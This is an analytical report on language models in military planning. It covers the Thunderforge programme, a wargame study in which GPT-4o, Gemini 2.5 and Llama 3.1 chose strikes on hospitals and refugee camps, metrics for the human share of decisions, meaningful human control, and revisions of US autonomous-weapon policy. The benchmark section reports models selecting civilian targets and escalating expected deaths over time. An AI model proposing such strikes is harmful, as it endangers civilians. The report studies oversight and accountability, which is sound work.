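Thunderforge is an American programme to bring language models into planning at real headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes software that takes in large amounts of operational data, drafts plans and orders, and tests courses of action in automated wargames. The system is designed to keep a person in the loop. The programme starts with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and the unit intends to extend it to every combatant command.

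Most public evidence about its use comes from the supplier. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises a 36 percent cut in planning time and "real-world results" from both commands. It does not explain which planning the company timed or how good the plans were.

The 36 percent time saving is far lower than the DASH figures, plausibly because drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. If every step took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the whole process by only about 8 percent. To save 36 percent, the software would have to speed up several steps, or drafting would have to take much longer than the average step. The advertisement does not show that any commander has used a Thunderforge plan in an actual operation.

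### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 propose lawful targets, a question on which the DASH results provide little evidence. The test used 90 simulated air conflicts. Each had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, a country's model read a summary of events, wrote out its reasoning and picked up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

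| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Only people can break the law of war, so the first two rows measure how often a model chose an action that would be unlawful for a person to order. The third row differs because a bridge can be a lawful target if it contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. Planners must still weigh the harm to civilians.

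A simulation gave a model up to 252 choices, since each of six countries could take three actions on each of 14 turns. If the countries used all of them, civilian strikes made up about 1.4 percent of Llama's choices and 0.4 percent of Gemini's. Although low for a game, these rates would be terrible for a headquarters that uses a model every day.

The choices also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths based on past attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If staff let a model keep revising a plan through a long crisis, its advice might therefore get worse.

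The benchmark cannot predict how often a fielded system would propose such strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes. The benchmark had no human comparison group. The models played governments, and no officer or lawyer reviewed their choices. Military versions of a model may have different training and safeguards, and the companies have released newer models since.

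The menu also labelled the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so the test measured whether a model would choose a correctly labelled civilian target. In Minab, the records reportedly labelled a school as a military facility, so a model that never picks a civilian target from Drinkall's menu could still recommend striking that school.

### Three plans and one bridge

A plan can limit a commander's choice even if everything in it is lawful and viable. Suppose an enemy brigade is two days from a river, and the commander wants to delay it. A model presents three plans, all of which attack the bridge. In the first, aircraft bomb it at night. In the second, a ship fires cruise missiles at it at dawn. In the third, jammers blind the air defences and drones attack it in the afternoon.

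The commander compares the danger to the aircrew, the cost of the missiles and the likely traffic, then chooses the night attack because the fewest civilians will be on the bridge then. The commander has made a real choice for a good reason, but people on the far bank need the bridge to reach the only hospital. Destroying the brigade's fuel store might have delayed the brigade just as long. The model may have ranked that plan fourth, or never drafted it because somebody had already entered the bridge as the target.

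The number of options offered is a poor measure of how much a person decides. The software in DASH 2 started with targets that were already identified, so its roughly 300 solutions per problem were all ways of attacking those targets.

This would not be an autonomous attack under any of the three definitions, because the commander ordered a strike on a specific bridge. Critics can object that the decision that cut off the hospital came earlier, as with the ranking of sites in the warehouse example. Defenders can point to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses almost exactly this case. When several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, it requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The commander compared three ways of hitting the bridge but never compared the bridge with the fuel store.

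That rule fits better than any definition of a weapon, but it helps only if someone knows the fuel store was an alternative. The United States has also not joined the protocol, so an American commander would rely mainly on the broader duty to take feasible precautions.

Human staffs do this too. Ohlund says that "any good staff officer" packages the options for the general, and he wants computers to do that work. A staff with a favourite plan can easily present three slight variations of it. People also think first of what they know. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that when he needed sensors on something, he thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued the software because it suggested things he would not have thought of.

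The model can also make it easier to reopen the question, because a commander who asks for a plan that spares the bridge might have one in under a minute, whereas the human planners in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes. But the commander has to think to ask. In a staff meeting, an engineer who knows the town might mention the hospital without being asked, and a headquarters that replaced the meeting with the software would lose the chance to hear about it that way.

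### One model for every headquarters

When several headquarters draft their plans with the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose ten headquarters face similar problems, and each has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the less harmful target. With ten independent staffs, three will overlook it on average, and the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer, the average is still three, but the chance that all ten overlook it is 30 percent. A senior officer comparing the plans might then take their agreement as confirmation.

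Real differences are smaller than this. Human staffs share doctrine, training and databases, so their mistakes are not independent. Models also vary from one run to the next: Llama attacked civilian targets in two-thirds of Drinkall's simulations. Still, replacing Llama with Gemini cut those strikes by about three-quarters, while moving the conflict from Eastern Europe to the South China Sea made no clear difference to how often a model attacked civilian targets. Drinkall concludes that choosing which model to buy is in effect choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If every headquarters used the same model, a purchasing office would make that choice for all of their commanders.

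Uniformity can also make errors faster to correct. If the projected fix in DASH 2 worked as claimed, an update could improve the advice in every headquarters overnight, whereas retraining thousands of planners would take years. The Air Force is building its system so that it can swap one company's tool for another's. That would help keep some variety, unless the competing products run on the same underlying model.

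A simpler safeguard would be to require at least one plan that achieves the commander's aim without attacking the target the others share. In the bridge example, this might lead the staff to consider the fuel store instead. If they found that no such plan worked, the commander would have a much better reason to destroy the bridge.

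## Measuring how much of a decision is the human's own

If a model drafts three plans for bombing a bridge and a commander picks one, the commander makes part of the decision, but the model has already narrowed the options. Engineers have tried to calculate how much of such a decision is the person's own, while philosophers and social scientists have mostly asked what kind of human involvement matters.

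### The uncertainty a machine leaves

The best-developed calculation is in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), by Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University. It measures the human share of a decision by how poorly the machine's output predicts the resulting action. The share is 0 if an officer always follows the machine, because the output then predicts every strike, and 1 if the officer's choices have no connection with the output, because knowing it then doesn't help predict them.

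They measure predictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If an officer says yes 95 times in 100, the entropy is 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses "yes" will nearly always be right. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome.

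The human share of a decision is H(Z|Y) / H(Z), where Z is the outcome, a strike or no strike, and Y is the machine's classification of the target. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the classification.

Suppose a model recommends a strike in half of the cases it examines, and staff strike only when it recommends one. The table shows the human share of the decision when staff approve 95 percent of the recommendations and when they approve 70 percent.

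| | 95% approved | 70% approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that end in a strike | 47.5% | 35% |
| Total uncertainty, H(Z) | 0.998 bits | 0.934 bits |
| Uncertainty left when the model recommends a strike | 0.286 bits | 0.881 bits |
| Uncertainty left when it does not | 0 | 0 |
| Average uncertainty left, H(Z\|Y) | 0.143 bits | 0.441 bits |
| Human share | 0.14 | 0.47 |

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to an imaginary weapon whose operator has a separate source of information, knows how good the machine is and rationally weighs that information against the machine's advice. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, the human share drops below 20 percent. When they are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor. The share also rises when the operator and the machine's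 designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. An operator who is much more afraid of killing civilians than the designers were has a reason to reject some of the machine's advice, even if the machine identifies targets more accurately.

The human share is the same for a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless somebody stops it, if timing makes no difference. In the warehouse example, the single proposal and the countdown could therefore both score 0.14, although Directive 3000.09 would treat only the countdown as autonomous. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This supports critics who think the definitions give too much weight to the final approval. But timing matters if the officer falls asleep, because only the countdown would then end in a strike.

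### Two reviewers who each reject 50

Douer and Meyer attribute to the human all the uncertainty that the machine leaves. That is reasonable for their imaginary operator, who departs from the machine's advice only for a good reason. Real officers may also depart from it because they are tired, rushed or careless, and this raises the score just as much. In the example above, an officer who decided on every recommendation by tossing a coin would score 0.62, and one who rejected nine in ten without reading them would score 0.82.

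Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each go through all of them and reject 50. One picks the 50 at random, while the other chooses them after reading the files.

| | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | about 5 | 45 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | about 45 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | about 95 | 55 |
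| Human share | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The careful reviewer prevents 40 more mistaken strikes but gets the same score, because the formula measures only how often each reviewer departs from the model's advice.

Careful agreement with a good model even lowers the human share. If a better model makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, a careful reviewer might reject ten recommendations, nine of which were mistaken. This reviewer now catches 90 percent of the mistakes, up from 45 percent, but the human share falls from 0.14 to 0.04. Douer and Meyer prove that a rational operator's share falls steadily as the machine improves. If an army set a minimum human share as a safeguard, its staff could meet it by using worse software or by rejecting sound recommendations.

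The measure is still useful. Douer and Meyer meant it to show designers when a person adds little, and a score near 0 is a good reason to look more closely. It also seems to correspond to something people notice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found in experiments that the human share calculated from people's behaviour and their sense of responsibility both rose with the share the theory predicted. But the random reviewer might also feel quite involved.

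Only cases with known errors can reveal the difference between the two reviewers. In an exercise with 20 planted errors, the random reviewer would catch one on average and the careful reviewer nine. Someone who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20, so the organisers would also have to count how many correct recommendations each reviewer rejected.

### Judging a single strike

The human share is an average over many decisions, and it assumes that people's habits stay the same. Nobody can calculate it for a single strike, which is often all an investigator has. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the second estimates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

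In their example, a warning system reports a real signal. The warning alone suggests a 72 percent chance that the signal is real, the person's own observation suggests 1 percent, and the two together give 8 percent. The person ignores the warning, but the warning turns out to be right. By their measures, the person supplied nearly 80 percent of the information, and the decision was entirely reasonable although it ended badly. Judging the decision this way protects people from being blamed in hindsight for a sensible choice.

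The reasonableness score has a technical weakness, because it depends on how many points the investigator gives each outcome. In the example, a correct decision gains 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With these values, accepting the warning would have scored almost 0. If every value were a tenth as large, the same choice would have scored 0.2 without being any better.

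The warehouse example shows a more serious problem. An officer who reads only the model's one-page proposal contributes no information, so the information score is 0. Approving the strike may still count as fully reasonable, because nothing on the page gives cause for doubt and reasonableness is scored only on what the officer knew. The duty to verify a target also covers what the officer could have found out, and an hour spent reading the forty reports would have turned up the driver's note about the flour.

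### Would the person have chosen otherwise?

Counterfactual tests compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. The result depends heavily on which change the investigator imagines.

One way to measure how much of a decision is a person's own is to check whether changing their answer would change the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, whose method Douer and Meyer describe, count how many other people's decisions would have to change before this person's became decisive. If the number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N+1). Suppose a panel of five officers approves a strike by majority vote. If the vote was three to two, each officer in the majority was decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If it was unanimous, two others would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each officer has a responsibility of one third.

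If one officer alone approves the warehouse strike, that officer scores 1, even if the approval took one second, because a refusal would have stopped the attack. The same officer's human share could be close to 0 if the officer approves every strike automatically. The two results are compatible because the first reflects the officer's power to stop this strike, and the second reflects how rarely the officer's judgment changed the outcome.

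*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports that Chockler and Halpern's method predicted people's judgments in experiments better than asking only whether someone's action had made a difference. The method therefore fits ordinary ideas about responsibility fairly well, but it leaves out what each person knew, which also affects how much blame they deserve.

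Another option is to compare people using AI with people working alone, as Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) do in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. If staff order six mistaken strikes in 100 on their own and ten with the model, the decision to introduce the model has added four. Qi and colleagues reduce the blame if the AI saves time or money. That reduction may suit essay grading, one of their examples, but it would be hard to defend as a rule about strikes that kill civilians.

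They call an individual error avoidable if people working alone would not have made it, and inevitable if they would have. They hold the AI responsible for avoidable errors, along with whoever designed the mechanism that decides when to ask a person for help. The word "inevitable" is misleading, as the school in Minab shows. The mistake was reportedly in the military's records, so analysts working without AI might have chosen the same building. The error would then count as inevitable, although someone could have prevented it by updating the record.

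This comparison still detects influence that approval rates miss. An analyst who reads the model's summary of the forty reports and then freely decides that the warehouse is a target has not approved a recommendation from the model. But if the analyst would have hesitated after reading the full reports, the summary changed the result. A headquarters could estimate such effects by giving other officers a sample of the original files without the model's output.

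Finding an influence does not show that it was harmful. If the model's summary had put the driver's note at the top and persuaded an eager officer to call off the strike, it would have changed the decision just as much. Orders sometimes matter more than the machine's advice. An officer in Gaza might have approved the same name without Lavender's score, because the army had made every member of Hamas's military wing a target.

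### Control that responds to reasons

Influence can be good or bad, so some philosophers ask whether the decision responded to the right considerations. Their work grew out of a political demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who gave little detail about what such control would require.

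In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that its actions can be traced back to at least one person who properly understands what it can do and what is morally at stake. They argue that being present or causing the result is not enough for control, because a person can press a button as a reflex or without understanding the machine.

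Tracking separates the two reviewers whom the entropy formula treats alike, because only the careful reviewer's rejections depend on whether a recommendation is wrong. For the warehouse, the test is whether the headquarters would still have ordered the strike if it had known that the shells were gone, and whether it had a way of learning this. If the model drops the driver's note and nobody opens the folder, the strike goes ahead whatever the note contains. The arrangement then fails to track the most important reason against the attack, although an officer approved it.

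A good enough machine could meet the tracking condition with hardly any human help. If the model removed the warehouse from the list because of the note, the arrangement would respond to the right reason even if the officer approved everything without reading it. The tracing condition keeps a person involved. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which applies the two conditions to AI in general, requires at least one person with both technical and moral understanding. Such a person may be hard to find for a general-purpose model. Its engineers know how it tends to fail but have probably never heard of the town, and the officer who knows the town may not know that the model leaves out details when a summary must fit on one page.

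*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to its user's immediate reasons while failing to respond to those further removed from the task. For example, a commander might ask a model to rank ten sites by their value to the enemy, but also want to keep the town's food supply intact. The ranking could be flawless by the measure requested and still take no account of the food supply.

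The same paper discusses an argument that a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to good reasons, and not just to whatever its user wants. In Gaza, if the officers' account is right, people set Lavender's cut-off score to produce the number of targets they wanted, so the software's output closely matched its users' wishes. On this argument it was still not under meaningful control, because those wishes gave too little weight to the reasons against killing civilians. Critics may reply that this turns a question about control into one about whether the policy was right, since a commander can be in full control of a wicked attack.

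Wood uses the example of a thermostat to make a similar objection. Someone sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a visiting colleague will become ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat cannot respond to the illness, but it is still under its owner's control, and the fault is the owner's. Wood concludes that a person can control an autonomous weapon by limiting in advance where, when and against what it operates. For example, a weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers should not be used near construction sites.

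This is a good argument about weapons that carry out a choice people have already made, but it applies less well to advice. The owner of a thermostat knows what 72 degrees means, but an officer who asks a model which of ten sites to attack does not yet know the answer. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload it onto, and a model that picks the target looks more like the second kind. Limits set in advance could still help. For example, an administrator could stop the model from recommending any building whose records nobody has confirmed in the past month.

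*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) sets a much stricter standard, under which humans must make every moral decision and no autonomous machine behaviour may influence the outcome. A torpedo meets this standard because people make the moral decision before it leaves the ship. A model that ranks possible targets does not, and a model that only summarises information would probably fail too if it selected what to leave out. The rule would remove the danger of hidden influence, but it would also prevent a model from warning people that a targeted warehouse now holds flour.

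### Agency spread across people and machines

Most of these tests start from one person and one machine. In a headquarters, however, one model may summarize the reports, another program may rank the sites, and several officers may each see part of the result. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls this distributed agency and argues that agency, the ability to make choices and act, arises from the way people and machines work together. Working practices fall on a spectrum from more room for human judgment to more room for the machine's output.

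Bode rejects the common idea that armed forces can assign each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better, because when a machine takes over a task, the person's remaining job changes too. Someone who used to search for targets might now watch a screen for rare mistakes, and people are bad at staying alert. Bode suggests that armed forces map their practices on the spectrum, watch how these shift over time and decide which shifts they can accept. Letting the machine do most of the data processing may be less of a problem than letting it nominate targets.

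Similarly, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) treats decision-support systems as active participants in decisions, and Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes thinking as spread across people, data, models, screens and institutions. Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement by how well it represents the situation, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and learns from feedback. By those standards, the problem in Minab began well before anyone reviewed the target, because the records were apparently out of date.

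Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that language models add a new risk to human judgment, because agents built on them take over some of the initiative and interpretation that used to belong to people, and that it may be impossible to remove this risk. A model that decides which of forty reports deserve attention does take over interpretation. But the officers who described their work in Gaza said they had approved targets with almost no judgment of their own, and their software was not a language model.

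The spectrum is useful for finding where judgment has moved, but it has no units, so two observers could put the same practice at different points and the theory would give them no way to settle who was right. Bode (2026) was more concrete in a talk at the United Nations, calling control "nominal" when people appear to perform a legal or safety function but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it. An outsider can check at least the time and information they had. Bode recommended giving users other sources against which to check the output, ways to challenge it, and records that carry concerns up and down the chain of command. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) extends this work to the whole life of a system, from before its development to a review after its use.

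Talk of distributed agency might make it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility. If a strike emerged from a network of people and programs, each person can blame the others. Bode wants people to keep exercising real judgment and does not conclude that distributed agency excuses them. *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), says more bluntly that accountability has to stay with human authority even when many people and machines contribute to the decision.

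### Blame and the nearest operator

Keeping a human accountable can also go wrong if the blame falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. As the person nearest to the technology, the operator takes the blame for a failure they could only partly control, which protects the technology's reputation.

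One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A clogged filter led to a shutdown, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the managers had known about the filter for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the gauge. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to an explanation that considers only their actions.

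An officer who approves a target from a model's list is in a similar position if the screen doesn't show the age of the records and the next file arrives in 20 seconds. Even if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision in Minab, that person was only the nearest operator. The people who left an old label in the database, and those who cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm, may have contributed more than the operator did.

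The pattern does not hold everywhere. The secret investigation into the 2018 strike in Somalia cleared the team even though the team had made mistakes. Elish's cases were public disasters with heavy press coverage, and a secret inquiry may be more likely to blame nobody than to blame the wrong person.

Not every operator who follows a machine is a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. An officer who had an hour, the original reports and the authority to say no, but approved the page without reading it, deserves a good part of the blame. If a commander had forbidden longer checks, more of the blame would shift from the officer to the commander.

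### Influence and liability

These accounts address different questions, and much of the confusion about "the human's share" comes from treating them as a single question. The table applies four of the questions to an officer who approves the warehouse strike after 20 seconds, despite having time to read the reports.

| Question | What decides it | This officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the model influence the decision? | Whether different output would have led to a different decision | Very probably |
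| Was the system autonomous? | Whether it could select and engage the target without human intervention | No, because the strike needed approval |
| Is the officer morally to blame? | What the officer knew, could have found out and was free to do | Yes, though the officer's superiors may share the blame |
| Is the officer legally responsible? | The officer's duties and the rules of the particular court | Possibly, for failing to take feasible precautions |

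A conclusion about one row does not establish a conclusion about another without further argument. A model can strongly influence a decision without making the system autonomous, just as a commander can be persuaded by an adviser and still make the decision. Even when a system is not autonomous, the person using it may not have exercised any judgment.

Legal responsibility is the hardest kind to express as a percentage. Douer and Meyer explain that in some civil cases, courts divide the damages among several parties according to how much each contributed. A calculated share might help in those cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal courts usually look for knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. Two people can each be fully guilty of the same crime, so a contribution from someone or something else does not reduce a person's guilt.

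The laws of war also place their duties on people. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the people using a system, not the system, must comply with the law and remain accountable for their legal judgments. The officer therefore cannot defend against a charge by showing that the human share of the decision was only 0.14. A share that low might even be evidence against the officer if it resulted from months of approving targets without checking them.

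A low share can also be a fair defence, for instance when the officer had no other information and no authority to wait. Investigators should then look further up the chain of command. A commander who ordered staff to approve a model's recommendations without looking at the intelligence may be fully liable for the strikes that followed, even if the commander never saw a recommendation.

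## Rewriting the US directive and the rival proposals

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before the armed forces use it. The review is meant to catch problems before a strike, whereas courts and investigators usually consider responsibility afterward. In American policy, the main practical effect of calling a weapon autonomous is that it usually has to pass this review.

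### Two approvals and several exemptions

The U.S. Department of Defense requires two approvals for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development, which normally begins once engineers have a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before fielding, meaning operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

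In the early review, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will break off or ask an operator if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they look for proof, such as realistic test results, adequate training and a completed legal review. Someone must also monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

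Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, as long as they attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The programme's managers should write down why an exemption applies.

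In the warehouse example, the guided bomb in the single proposal is semi-autonomous and exempt. The countdown, in which a drone attacks unless an officer objects, is also supervised, but bombing a warehouse is not local defence, so it would need both approvals, provided the model and the drone count as one weapon system. If the maker delivered the countdown as an optional setting, the system would need those approvals even at a headquarters that never switched it on. If a headquarters added the setting later, the regional commander would have to obtain approval first.

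The review has its own weaknesses. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. The review does not cover early research or rule out any weapon in advance. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

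Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviewers are. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment to DefenseScoop (2023) on the review of any specific weapon. There is also no public example of a review involving a general-purpose model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

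### When the task changes with each instruction

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, and the change takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. This rule is easy to apply to a missile. If engineers retrain a tank-hunting missile to hunt ships, its target set has changed.

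Suppose the reviewers have approved the countdown for attacks on ammunition stores in one district. The directive does not discuss general-purpose models, so the table's treatment of each change is an interpretation.

| Change | Probable treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The supplier delivers a new version of the model | A change of algorithm, needing review if it goes beyond the approved scope |
| An administrator connects the model to a larger armed drone | A modified weapon, probably needing review |
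| Staff add repair workshops to the model's standing instructions | A change of target set, although no engineer has altered the software |
| An officer asks for "anything that supplies the northern brigade" | Probably ordinary use, although the answer may include repair workshops |

The standing instruction and the officer's question can both lead to the same workshop being listed, but only the instruction looks like a modification. Treating every such question as a change to the weapon would be unworkable. If staff sent the model 200 requests a day and one in 100 involved targets outside the approval, the officials would have to conduct two new reviews a day. They could avoid this by approving the system for "military objectives" in general, but then hardly any request would trigger a review.

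Testing raises a similar problem. The directive calls for extra tests of each new "operating state", as the Pentagon's testing office directs. A gun may have only a few such states, but a model with ten permissions that an administrator can switch on or off has 1,024 possible combinations, not counting the variety of requests users can type.

On a more workable reading, the reviewers approve a set of limits and separate software enforces them. That software could check that a target lies inside the district, that the drone is an approved type and that the approval is less than a day old. It could not easily check that the building is an ammunition store, because this depends on the model's reading of the forty reports. If the model missed the lorry driver's note, the flour store would pass as an approved kind of target. The limits would still keep the model from choosing a target in the next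 town.

None of this applies to the single proposal. The model there is not part of an autonomous weapon and never had a first review, so a change in its work cannot trigger a second one.

### The order to update the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The first two versions were more than ten years apart, and Horowitz described the changes in the second as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

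The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain, and does not specify whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should change. Under the update, the Pentagon is to adopt AI deliberately and keep to systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the administration's wider policy on AI. That policy directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable.

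The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make the trigger for new reviews easier to apply, because the Pentagon would know about each new version of a model in time to ask whether it needed a review. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Reviewers of general-purpose models will need these methods.

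The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, and whether the Pentagon has issued one is unconfirmed. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public version. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that Pentagon leaders had set deadlines for establishing the new command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

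A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the 90-day schedule in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents to turn host countries against American bases. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The existing directive does not cover such systems unless they are part of a weapon, so a full answer would require a wider directive or a separate rule.

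### The texts in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own framework on 10 June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the framework supports wide use of these weapons but would put much of the directive into law. The framework keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists what a system needs to make that judgment possible. An operator must be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control, and must receive enough data to do so. The system must also keep records of target selection "data and logic".

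Those records could be the most useful part for language models. For the warehouse, a record of the data would show that the forty reports included the driver's note, and perhaps whether the model had opened it. The logic is harder to record because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, whereas investigators can trace a classifier's score to a set threshold. They should therefore put more weight on a log of the documents, instructions and settings than on the language model's explanation.

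The committee would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could show that a mistake is recurring even if several headquarters have each seen it only once. Liang adds that the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work as expected. But the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave its staff without time to do the tests.

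The Senate text's provisions concern both autonomous weapons and military AI, but Liang does not specify whether a program that only recommends targets would have to meet the full list of requirements. Most of them are written for a system that can act. When a model has written one page and is waiting for an officer, the officer has nothing to stop or take over.

The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June went further in one respect. It would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Planning comes well before a weapon engages anything, so such a directive could cover a model that offers a commander a single proposal,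 or even one that offers three ways to bomb the same bridge.

A function-based definition risks being too broad. Planning software also books tankers, checks fuel and drafts timetables, and the three senior officials could not review all of it. Liang describes the House text as less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. The Pentagon might settle the problem with a few sentences of guidance.

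Both texts had passed only their committees when Liang wrote about them in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*. Liang described the Senate framework's prospects in the full Congress as uncertain. What has happened to either text since then is unconfirmed.

### Counting targeting software as a weapon

CSIS's direct response to the President's order would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets" after activation "without further intervention" by an operator. Its researchers argue that officials still read the existing definition as if it described a drone or a missile, while the decision about what to strike is moving into the software that directs the drones.

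The CSIS wording would help with the countdown. Under the 2023 directive, it matters whether the model at headquarters and the drone form one weapon system, and a programme manager who wanted to avoid a review could argue that they don't. Under the CSIS wording, the model is an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can choose a building and send a drone to attack it without anyone's approval. The model in the batch plan would also count if it is allowed to replace an empty site with another that nobody has approved.

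But CSIS's proposal keeps the test of human intervention. In the single-proposal case, an officer has to approve the strike, and approval is an intervention even if it takes 20 seconds, so the software remains outside the definition. Lavender and the Maven Smart System also remain outside it, based on how officers and officials have described their use. CSIS presents its change as extending the definition to the software "where the decision to strike is made", but a person formally makes the decision in these cases, so the new wording doesn't bring the systems under the definition.

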